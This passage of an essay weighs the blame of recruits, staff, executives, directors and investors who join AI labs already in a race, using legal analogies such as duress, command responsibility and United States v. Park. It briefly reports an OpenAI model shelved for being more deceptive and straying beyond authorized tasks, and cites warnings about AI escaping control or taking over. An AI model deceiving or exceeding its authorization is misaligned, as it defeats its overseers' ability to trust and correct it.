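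An engineer whose start-up a lab buys in the same month can read the same news as the new recruit, but she did not choose to join, so the argument fails at its first step until she has had a fair chance to find other work. (Her old bosses, who negotiated the sale, did choose.)

Some critics of the labs hold that people have a duty to find out what a company is doing before they join it. That seems right, though how much they should find out depends on the stakes and on how easy it is to find out. A recruit to a company whose own leaders say the technology might kill everyone should look harder than a new supermarket cashier, and she could learn most of what matters in an evening.

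A graduate deciding whether to join a lab may rely on advisers, within limits. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, listed jobs at AI labs as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. Ellen complained that readers could click straight through to an application without seeing the article in which the organization urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining a possible "huge force for harm". 80,000 Hours replied that a lab job, even outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. A graduate who trusted the listing was not reckless, so she would generally keep her excuse under the Model Penal Code's approach. She might lose it under the stricter English standard of what she ought to have known, because the warning was a few clicks away.

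Most people labs want to hire could work somewhere else. Critics who advise against joining point out that anyone good enough for a research job at a leading lab can do good research outside one, for example at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Another job makes joining avoidable only if the person could reasonably take it, and a graduate with debts and one offer has less choice than a well-known researcher with five. A researcher may also say that only the labs let people study the newest models before release. If that is true, she could have taken another job but could not have done that work there. Joining was still avoidable, but she had a reason to join, and the argument so far leaves out such reasons.

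### Joining to make the danger smaller

The claim that people can never plead a pressure they freely accepted needs an exception for those who accepted it for a good reason, as in the Model Penal Code. A doctor who flies out to an epidemic, for example, knows that exhaustion and shortages will pressure her to skip precautions. If she reuses a pair of gloves on a terrible night, it would be unfair to tell her that she has no excuse because she chose to come. The best defence of lab employees is that many of them also joined for a good reason, to reduce the danger.

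The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full account of such a reason in November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to help Anthropic design the character and values of its Claude models. The first three steps of the argument apply to him as strongly as to anyone. He freely left a job he was proud of, after years of research on how AI might seek power and deceive people. In the essay announcing the move, he estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that the technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He thought Anthropic itself might well play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that everyone who works there should face this.

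Carlsmith did not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, justified the risk of building it with current knowledge. In his view, the only justification that could work is that somebody else might build it instead. This is the race plea as a justification. He is wary of it, and notes that people can also misuse it when their real motive is to be involved.

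But Carlsmith was deciding whether to take a job, not whether to build superintelligence. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked, and he said this judgment did not settle whether he should work there. He reasoned that a new employee, by default, strengthens whatever an organization is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful organization therefore needs specific reasons to think her own work counteracts the harm, and some people have them.

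Carlsmith was right to separate whether a lab should exist from whether someone may work there. A prison may be so brutal that it ought to close, and its doctor may still be right to treat the prisoners until it does. But the doctor would be wrong to certify them fit for a beating, so a good deal depends on what the job involves. Carlsmith also accepted that a job that does good overall might still be impermissible. His answer rested largely on a strong intuition that certain safety researchers he knew, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, were right to work where they did. That intuition is rather weak support, since most people are poor judges of whether their friends should have taken their jobs.

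Critics of joining think the good reason for doing so is usually an illusion. They say safety work at a lab tends to make its products easier to sell. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and which proved a breakthrough for commercial chatbots. Ellen adds that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealists and lobby politicians. Critics also doubt that a newcomer will influence a large company more than it influences her.

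The usual reply is that the labs will keep building AI whether or not careful people join them, and that safety research protects nobody until someone inside a lab applies it. On this view, even a tiny increase in the chance that things go well would be a great achievement for one career. But a recruit can easily imagine making such a difference and has almost no way to check it. The critics' case is therefore strongest against a recruit who has only a general hope of being a good influence. It is weaker against someone like Carlsmith, who had a specific job and could say how it might help, although he acknowledged that most of the danger may come from models that ignore the instructions he would help write.

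The defence also gets weaker as the work gets closer to racing. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has written in a forum discussion that the work reduces the risk of human extinction on balance, but that there is about a 25 per cent chance it is a horrible mistake. Others who do this work value it because it gives Anthropic more influence. These are reasons for doing the work, but it speeds up the race directly, and the good they hope for depends on what the company's leaders later do with their influence.

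Someone with a good reason to enter a risky situation should still take precautions, and Carlsmith took several. Before he joined, Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value. If he came to think that joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave. When a reader asked why he would take shares, he answered that he cared about what he could donate and about his own freedom and family. He said he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

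These precautions benefit everyone else because they make it easier for him to refuse to go along with something wrong. They also weaken his excuse if he does go along with it, since he can afford to leave and could hardly plead later that he had no choice.

A recruit who had a good reason for joining a racing lab is not at fault for joining, but that reason does not excuse everything she does at the lab. We can forgive an exhausted doctor for reusing her gloves, but not for selling her patients' medicine. Someone who joins a lab to catch dangerous models, and then approves one she knows is dangerous in order to meet a launch date, has abandoned the purpose that made it reasonable for her to be there.

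### The next candidate

Many recruits have the simpler defence that their joining hardly changes anything. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He is in poor health, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

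If only the consequences matter, George should plainly take the job. Williams doubted this, and was sure it was not obvious. He thought each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George must set aside his deepest commitments whenever somebody worse is waiting to take his place, other people's plans determine how he must live.

The fact that a lab could hire someone else is a weaker excuse for joining than it looks. Suppose that a recruit would do 100 units of work a year on making a lab's models more capable, and that the next candidate would be 90 per cent as productive. If she turns the job down, the lab loses only 10 units. But if she takes it, the other candidate may go to a second lab and displace somebody 90 per cent as productive as he is, which adds 9 units there. The person he displaces may then add 8.1 units at a third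 lab in the same way. Her decision would then have added 27.1 units across the three labs, and the total approaches 100 as the chain gets longer. It stays at 10 only if the candidate she beat does no such work anywhere else.

The same arithmetic applies to any good she hopes to do. If the next candidate for a safety job would do it 90 per cent as well, she can claim credit for only a tenth of the benefit, at least at that lab. If she discounts the harm because she is replaceable but still takes full credit for the good, she has to explain the difference, and sometimes she can. One reader who disagreed with Ellen argued that whoever takes the job instead will probably be less worried about safety, which is roughly what the older chemist told George.

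Even if the true figure is 10 units, it does not answer the charge of voluntary exposure, which is that the recruit chose to put herself under a certain pressure and now offers that pressure as her excuse. That charge does not depend on her having made the lab much faster. If a man takes a job with a haulage firm, knowing that it makes its drivers work eighteen hours at a stretch, and then falls asleep at the wheel and hits someone, he can't clear himself by proving that the next applicant would have been nearly as tired. Similarly, Fitzpatrick's plea of duress would have been no better if the IRA had had a queue of volunteers.

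The size of the difference a recruit makes does matter indirectly. If she adds only a little to the harm, a smaller benefit can outweigh it, so she can more easily show that she had a good reason to join. The fact that someone else would have taken the job weakens the case against taking it, but she still needs a good reason to join.

Calculating each recruit's effect separately also misses their combined effect. Each of a thousand recruits may be right that the lab would not have missed her, although together they make up most of its research staff. Ellen makes a related argument for a public norm against lab jobs. If advisers stopped recommending those jobs and said why, a whole community might change its mind at once, and the next candidate might not apply either.

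### Finding out later

A person can join a lab blamelessly and later learn something that bears on whether to stay. The moral argument, like Lord Bingham's rule in *Hasan*, can cover remaining as well as joining. For example, a researcher might have joined OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023 because the company had promised it so much computing power. By the summer of 2024 the team was gone, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, had left, warning that growth was coming before safety. She did nothing wrong by joining, but once she knew this, the argument applied to her decision to stay.

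She does not become blameworthy as soon as she hears bad news. The news may be wrong or the problem temporary, and a responsible person finds out more, raises the matter with her managers and gives them a chance to respond. She also needs time to find another job. But if she is still there two years later, with the same worries and no better answers, she has made a choice almost as deliberate as joining.

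Leaving can be expensive. Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest (become theirs) in instalments, typically over several years, and employees who resign lose the rest. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, mentioned "many soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" among the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. For some of them, one more year's shares may be worth more than most people earn in a lifetime, but someone who already has ten million dollars is under little financial pressure to stay. A recent arrival with debts, a family to support and no vested shares has a much better excuse for staying.

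Visas can make leaving even harder. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa needs an employer to sponsor him. If he resigns, he generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave the country. The employer most likely to hire an AI engineer that quickly is another AI lab, where he would be under much the same pressure. He is closer to being forced to stay than a colleague who would only lose some shares. Still, he knew about his visa when he took the job, so he had a reason to make other plans before he needed them.

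A workplace can also keep people by changing them. Some critics of lab jobs argue that people overestimate how much they will influence an organization and underestimate how much it will influence them. If so, an employee who decides in her fourth year whether to stay may no longer judge the lab as she would have on her first day. This brings back Vargas's problem, since the employee's judgement has changed in ways she did not choose. But Jeff at fifteen had no idea what he was doing to his future staff, whereas the effect of colleagues and money on people's opinions is well known. A recruit can guard against it by writing down at the start what would make her leave, and by not getting used to spending the whole salary. If she takes no such precautions, we can trace some of her later blindness to that omission.

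### Whether speaking up is enough

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter's central request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown.

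Signing the open letter cannot have felt very rebellious. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement in which OpenAI itself said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to help build the tools to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ nearly 10,000 people, so even if every signatory worked at one of those two companies, roughly seven in eight employees still did not sign, though some of them may have agreed with the letter.

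The letter does make the signatories' excuses easier to believe. A shopkeeper who says his debts force him to overwork his staff is more credible if he has tried to renegotiate the debts. Likewise, employees who ask a government to relieve the pressure of the race give us some reason to think they do not welcome it. They are also conferring and acting together, which the passengers in Feinberg's train robbery could not do. A researcher who cannot slow her lab by herself, as its executives might, can at least join the people trying to make a slowdown possible.

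But a signature also proves what a person knew and when, so someone who signed in July and is still racing in December cannot say that the danger had not occurred to her. Signing doesn't change the work she does, either. A bomber crewman who wrote to his Member of Parliament against the bombing of cities and then flew on the next raid would still have taken part in it.

Dissent does more to clear a person when it concerns the particular wrong she is asked to commit. A researcher who refuses to approve a test she thinks inadequate, and puts her reasons in writing, has not taken part in that wrong, even if her manager finds someone else to approve it. If she has also carried out her other duties honestly, there may be little left to blame her for.

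People at the labs disagree about whether to do this in public. Some safety researchers think public criticism would embarrass their employer and they would lose the influence they joined to have. Their critics reply that if experts inside the labs keep quiet, politicians will conclude that the experts are not very worried. Quiet influence can be a good reason to stay, but it is easy to claim and outsiders can't see it, so a person who gives this reason should at least be able to tell herself what she has changed.

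The value of dissent as a defence also depends on what people risk by dissenting. OpenAI staff had reason to wonder about that risk when news broke on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent audit.

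In a letter published a week later, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They said such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

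OpenAI's account is quite different. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly explain what each of the three had done, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

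If the researchers are right, their former colleagues have a better excuse for keeping quiet than they had in September. That excuse would not cover taking part in something seriously wrong, and it would be weaker for anyone who joined after the news broke, since she would have known how the company treated people who spoke up. If OpenAI is right, employees who follow the rules can criticize the company without risking their jobs. Some may still be afraid, because an employee who doesn't know which rule her colleagues broke can't be sure she is following it. An honest and reasonable fear can partly excuse someone even when it is mistaken.

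Whichever account is true, the consequences of dissent at a lab are much milder than those Shepherd feared. Korbak describes losing his badge and walking out of the building with a security guard. Losing a job can cause serious hardship, particularly for someone whose visa depends on it, but most people who can get work at a leading lab will recover.

Resigning is not always better than staying. An employee who leaves gives up whatever good she was doing, and her replacement may be less careful. Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger at Anthropic, and each could have had good reasons for what he did. The case for leaving is clearest when the reason for joining has gone. Suppose a lab closes a researcher's safety team, she objects, and her managers move her to a group whose task is to release the next model before a rival does. The work she joined to do no longer exists there.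 If she stays to collect another two years of shares, her decision is understandable, but she is responsible for it and can't blame it on the race.

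## Executives and directors who take over a lab already in the race

A researcher who objects to her lab's pace can refuse to do her share of the work. A chief executive can postpone the whole model, and a board can replace the chief executive. Many of the excuses latecomers give depend on how little one person can do, so those excuses are weaker for people in more senior positions.

Leaders also speak for the lab, and when they do they have to accept its past, as the trustees of a bankrupt company do. Some people speak for a lab without controlling its pace. Hsiao (2026) reports in *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs* that in November 2026 OpenAI appointed Hazelbaker, who had run corporate affairs at Uber, to shape how it deals with the public. Anyone in that post can be to blame for a misleading defence of the company's speed.

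A candidate for a top job at a lab can look for problems before accepting. She can ask for the safety reports and insist on the authority to delay a release. If she does neither, she is to blame for some of the limits she later faces in the job.

### Who leads the labs now

Few chief executives have been in this position, because founders still run several of the leading labs. Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind all helped found the organizations they lead. The closest example of a successor is Sundar Pichai, who replaced Google co-founder Larry Page as the company's chief executive in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind.

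Successors are more common one level below chief executive. Jakub Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017, after its founding, and became chief scientist in 2024 when the co-founder Ilya Sutskever left.

Most real cases, though, involve directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, joined it in November 2023. *OpenAI备战2027IPO 任命两大金融CEO入董事会* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, and retired general Paul Nakasone among his fellow directors. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment with a possible public share offering in 2027. Anthropic has also brought in outsiders, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined its board in 2025.

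### OpenAI's change of board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company over the weekend. The board then appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear had played no part in founding OpenAI, and two months earlier he had written that if AI was advancing at a speed of 10, he would like it to slow to a 1 or 2.

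He was in charge for about three days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, a director since 2018. None of the three was a founder, and Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

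Nobody could reasonably blame Shear for the pace of OpenAI's work that week. He had the title, but if the staff had carried out their threat, he would have had almost no one to direct. His case shows that a leader's formal position can overstate their power.

Shear's time at OpenAI is weaker evidence that a new leader cannot slow a lab down, because he never tried to. He said when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have accepted without its support for selling OpenAI's models. The staff were defending a popular boss against directors who had barely explained why they fired him, and many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. They might have reacted differently to a leader who gave good reasons for a delay.

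The new directors had much longer to act. Taylor did not start the race, and on his first day he could fairly have said that others had set its pace. By December 2026 he had chaired the board for three years, during which OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and two others. The directors were able to ask why, so they can't blame the founders for the closures.

### Crimes committed before the commander arrived

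International judges have similarly argued at length over whether the doctrine of command responsibility applies to a military commander who took over after his subordinates committed war crimes. Under the doctrine, a commander is criminally responsible if he knew, or had reason to know, that his subordinates were about to commit war crimes or had committed them, and he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the culprits.

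Amir Kubura became acting commander of a Bosnian army brigade on 1 April 1993. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) alleged that the brigade's troops had killed people at Dusina on 26 January, before he took command. They said that Kubura knew or had reason to know about this, and that as the new commander he had a duty to punish the killers.

The appeal judges ruled for Kubura by three votes to two in the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), usually called *Hadžihasanović* after another defendant. The majority relied mainly on the principle of legality, which allows a court to punish only what was clearly a crime at the time. They found no military manual or earlier case that explicitly made a new commander responsible for crimes his troops committed before he took command,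 and several treaties seemed to weigh against it. They accepted that reasonable people could disagree. Because the ruling is mainly about what a court may punish without clear warning, it gives little support to the idea that a new commander does nothing wrong by ignoring a massacre.

David Hunt, one of the two dissenters, thought the duty to punish was so obvious that nobody had bothered to write it down. He imagined a commander admitting that his men had "committed an atrocious massacre the week before I assumed command", but denying any duty to punish them. In Hunt (2003), *Separate and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge David Hunt*, he warned of a "gaping hole" in the protection of victims, because a court could convict neither commander if the old one left before learning of a crime and the new one learned of it but did nothing.

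The other dissenter, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, added that soldiers may take a new commander's inaction as encouragement to repeat the crime. But he also said, in the *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, that a trial court could halt a case if the time that had passed before the commander took over made it unfair to continue, and that it could consider how quickly personnel had changed. Even Enver Hadžihasanović's defence lawyers had conceded that a commander who learns of an old crime "cannot turn a blind eye", though they denied that this made him guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility.

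None of the five judges thought that Kubura had inherited the guilt of the killers. The dissenters, who wanted to let the charge go ahead, insisted that a commander answers for his own failure to act and does not become a party to his soldiers' crime. *Unravelling the Confusion Concerning Successor Superior Responsibility in the ICTY Jurisprudence* (Leiden Journal of International Law, 2010) argues that the whole dispute depends on this distinction. If command responsibility meant sharing in the soldiers' crime, someone who arrived afterwards could not share in it, but if it means the commander's own failure to act, he can be guilty of that on any day he is in charge.

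The same question arose five years later in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008). Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in besieged Srebrenica, where guards and others beat Serb prisoners, some of them to death. The trial judges gave him two years in prison for failing to prevent some of these crimes. They also said that if a commander had control when the time came to punish a crime, it should not matter whether he had it when the crime took place, but they considered themselves bound by the 2003 ruling.

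The appeal judges acquitted Orić on other grounds. By three votes to two, they declined to reconsider the 2003 ruling, because the only identified culprit from the earlier period had never served under him. Judges Liu and Schomburg dissented. Shahabuddeen agreed with them that the ruling was wrong, so three of the five judges rejected it, which he called "a new majority of appellate thought". He counted fourteen judges of the tribunal who had taken that view at one time or another. But he voted to leave the ruling in place because he did not want to overturn it by a bare majority that included himself, one of the original dissenters.

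The dissenters' view fits the moral question better, because we can criticize people even if no statute warned them in advance. A new chief executive at OpenAI would have had no part in July's attack on Hugging Face. But if she discovered that a manager had hidden evidence about it and she kept him in his post, she would be at fault, even though both the attack and the concealment happened before her time.

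A new leader's responsibility for the pace of a lab's work is less disputed, because that work continues after the leader arrives. One of the charges against Kubura concerned prisoners at a music school in Zenica. According to the indictment, soldiers mistreated them from January 1993 until at least January 1994. The 2003 ruling protected Kubura only for the months before April 1993. A founder's decision to enter the race is over, like the killings at Dusina, but if a lab is still cutting its safety tests short to keep up with rivals, its present leader can stop this. The comparison is imperfect, because an officer knows that he must stop soldiers from beating prisoners, while sensible people disagree about how fast a lab should move, and a leader can be at fault for the pace only if it is wrong.

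### An executive who says he was powerless

American food law offers a business example. In 1970 federal inspectors wrote to John Park, the president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, about filthy conditions at its Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 they found signs of rodents at its Baltimore warehouse, then wrote to him again. Conditions were better when they returned in March 1972, but they still found contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said he had left the matter to people he trusted, in a company with about 36,000 employees.

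The jury convicted Park, who was fined a total of $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). An executive is guilty under the Court's rule if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation or promptly correct it, and he did not do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that he took part in the violation or meant it to happen. But he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

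This is too strict to be a general test of blame. The Court was interpreting a law that protects people from dangerous food they cannot inspect, and the penalty was small. The defence of powerlessness is more useful here, because it suits a newcomer. Responsibility comes with the post, so a successor is responsible as soon as she can use its powers, but she has a good defence for anything she has not yet had time to correct. The letter about Philadelphia also counted against Park, because it gave him notice that his system of delegation did not work. A lab's new leader can likewise rely on the safety team's assurances at first, but less so once such assurances have proved wrong.

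An executive who pleads powerlessness also has to say what he was powerless to do. Suppose Park had told the jury that every supermarket chain had rats and that shoppers would not pay for cleaner warehouses. That might have shown that he couldn't clean up the industry, but he could still have cleaned up his own company's warehouse in Baltimore. Executives who use the race as an excuse often blur this distinction. No chief executive can stop the race between AI labs, but the charge against her is usually about what her own lab does.

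A single director has less power than a chief executive, and some directors have more than others. Vélez and Vince each have one vote among many and are not known for their expertise in AI, so they will have to rely on others for a while. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September, will not have to, because he worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback there. He now sits on the committee that can halt a release, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article about the appointment.

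When Christiano announced his move to OpenAI, he said there was a substantial risk that AI would soon escape human control for good, and that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on course to make that risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November he was calling for a pause and predicting that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Wanting to reduce the risk is about as good a reason for taking the post as anyone could have, and it also sets the standard for judging him. If the committee approves a model that he thinks too dangerous, he has a good defence if he voted against it, but not if he voted for it because a rival was about to release something similar.

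### The best case for a successor

The strongest defence of a successor starts from what she inherits, including her predecessors' computing contracts and a half-trained model. Amodei has written that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A new leader who stopped work for half a year might leave her lab in fourth place and short of money.

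A new chief executive who wants to slow the lab down might not succeed. The staff own shares whose value depends on growth, and they could leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The board could dismiss her, or founders who still hold the controlling votes could replace the directors who support her. Her successor would then carry on at the old pace, or faster to make up for lost time, and the lab would have lost the one leader who wanted to slow it down. A careful executive might reasonably keep the business steady for some months while she learns how it works and wins people over.

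The judges in *Orić* similarly said that a commander must take measures showing that he "genuinely tried", but only measures within his material powers. A new chief executive's powers may be quite small at first, so a critic who demands a dramatic announcement in her first week is probably asking for the wrong thing. In one respect her position is harder than that of a founder such as Amodei, because her staff did not join a company she had helped to create.

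The argument is persuasive for the first few months and for anything that depends on rivals' agreement. Whether it can excuse a longer failure to act depends on how much choice the people running labs really have.

### Two delays in 2026

Two decisions in autumn 2026 suggest that these executives have some freedom to hold back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests, in which the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI gave up a launch during a close race and was still near the front afterwards. This is only moderate evidence of self-restraint, because customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions either.

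Anthropic's decision is better evidence, because no incident forced it. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work from teams that advance its models' abilities, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A successor could give the same orders, although she would have less authority with the staff than a founder does.

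Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does.

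This estimate suggests that the delay set Anthropic back by only a few days, which makes it harder for a rival to claim that a similar delay would lose it the race. The delay could still be expensive in lost sales. A successor might also cite the estimate to show that slowing down is futile, but postponing dangerous capabilities was not the only aim. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

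On these figures, leaders also have more effective measures available. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait for as long as AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from one uncertain model, but they suggest that a two-week wait before a model is used in AI research can slow progress more than a six-week delay elsewhere. A leader who wants to slow her lab down therefore has to find out where a delay would have the most effect.

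Leaders can also try to change the race. Pachocki has proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they understand and can monitor AI systems better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other proposals, because developers could game the measure. A company gives up little by making a proposal, so it does not prove much about Pachocki or OpenAI. Still, a leader who says her lab cannot slow down alone should be willing to state the terms on which it would slow down with others.

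Labs don't always use the freedom they have. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by doing so and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. One voluntary delay therefore doesn't prove that every later decision was free, but a leader who claims to have had no choice should explain what made the later decision different.

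### A chief executive appointed today

Suppose that in December 2026 the founder of a large lab retires and the board appoints Ruth Calder, who has spent her career running hospitals. Before accepting, she asked the directors whether she could delay a release on her own authority, and they said yes. She finds that the lab has cut its safety tests from six weeks to two because a rival is moving faster. The next model is due out in three weeks. The lab pays $20 billion a year for computing and can cancel a quarter of that with 90 days' notice.

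On her first day, Calder is not to blame for the founding of the lab, the contracts or the shortened tests. She knew she was joining a race, but she took the reasonable precaution of making sure she would have some power over the lab's part in it. If a reporter asks why the tests are so short, she can truthfully say that she has just arrived and will find out.

She can give that answer for longer about some decisions than about others. She can postpone the release with one instruction, so if she reads the safety team's objections in her second week and lets the model go out anyway, the decision is hers. Cancelling some of the computing takes at least three months, and she would be foolish to do it before she understood what the lab needs. Changing the staff's habit of treating every rival's launch as an emergency might take years.

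Now suppose it is December 2027. The tests still take two weeks, and the lab has released three more models after testing them that way. Calder never ordered a review. In June she signed a new computing contract for another $10 billion a year, because the lab was growing and its rivals were buying too. Although she did not found the lab, she has had the time and authority to lengthen the tests, so she is at fault for the past year's tests if they were too short.

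Her excuse has also changed. When she says that the lab can't afford to slow down, she is partly describing the contract she signed in June. If signing it was careless, the prior-fault bar now applies to her for the same reason it applies to founders, because she helped create the pressure she now uses as an excuse. But it applies only to the pressure she added. The $20 billion a year that she inherited is still her predecessor's doing, except for the part she could have cancelled and had good reason to cancel.

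A year is also a long time in this field. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a lab's human researchers entirely sometime in 2027. They may be wrong, but Calder could have read the forecast before she started. Like somebody who takes over a hospital as an epidemic is starting, she cannot spend the usual year getting to know the place.

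Calder might have a better defense of the same unchanged policy. Perhaps she ordered a review in January and outside experts told her that two weeks of testing was enough. Her justification would then be as good as the experts' reasons. Or perhaps she ordered six weeks of testing, and in March the directors broke their promise and overruled her. She would then have had no power over the length of the tests, at least while she kept the job, and she would have to decide whether she could still do enough good there to stay. But she could no longer tell the public that competition had left the lab no choice, because she had seen the board choose the shorter tests.

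## Investors who buy into a racing lab

When executives say they can't slow down, they partly mean that investors expect growth. Investors have a weaker excuse, because they can choose not to invest. But they differ in what they knew, what they chose and what their money paid for. Someone whose pension fund bought a few dollars' worth of a lab is in a very different position from the person who led its first funding round.

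### Where the money goes

An investor gives a lab new capital only by buying shares from the lab itself. When its public offering closed in November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion. About $2 billion more went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. In a separate private sale, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, paid Anthropic about $26 billion. People who have since bought shares on the stock exchange have paid other investors rather than Anthropic. Similarly, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, the money went to FTX's creditors.

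Buying existing shares can still help a lab a little. If enough people buy them, the price rises, and the lab can raise more money from each new share it issues.

Savers in index funds are further removed. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, so its manager does not pick them one by one. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, a list of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December 2026, and funds that track the list will have to buy its shares (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). Those funds hold more than $800 billion in total and are expected to buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026). On these figures, a saver with $10,000 in a typical fund of this kind would own about $75 worth of Anthropic.

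| Investor | Knew of the race? | Chose this lab? | Gave it new capital? | Gained control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding backer | Usually | Yes | Yes, when the lab had little else | Some influence, perhaps a board seat |
| Buyer of new shares in a later round or public offering | Yes, or could easily have found out | Yes | Yes, in far larger amounts | Little; some large partners have no votes |
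| Buyer of existing shares | Yes, or could easily have found out | Yes | No | Almost none at Anthropic |
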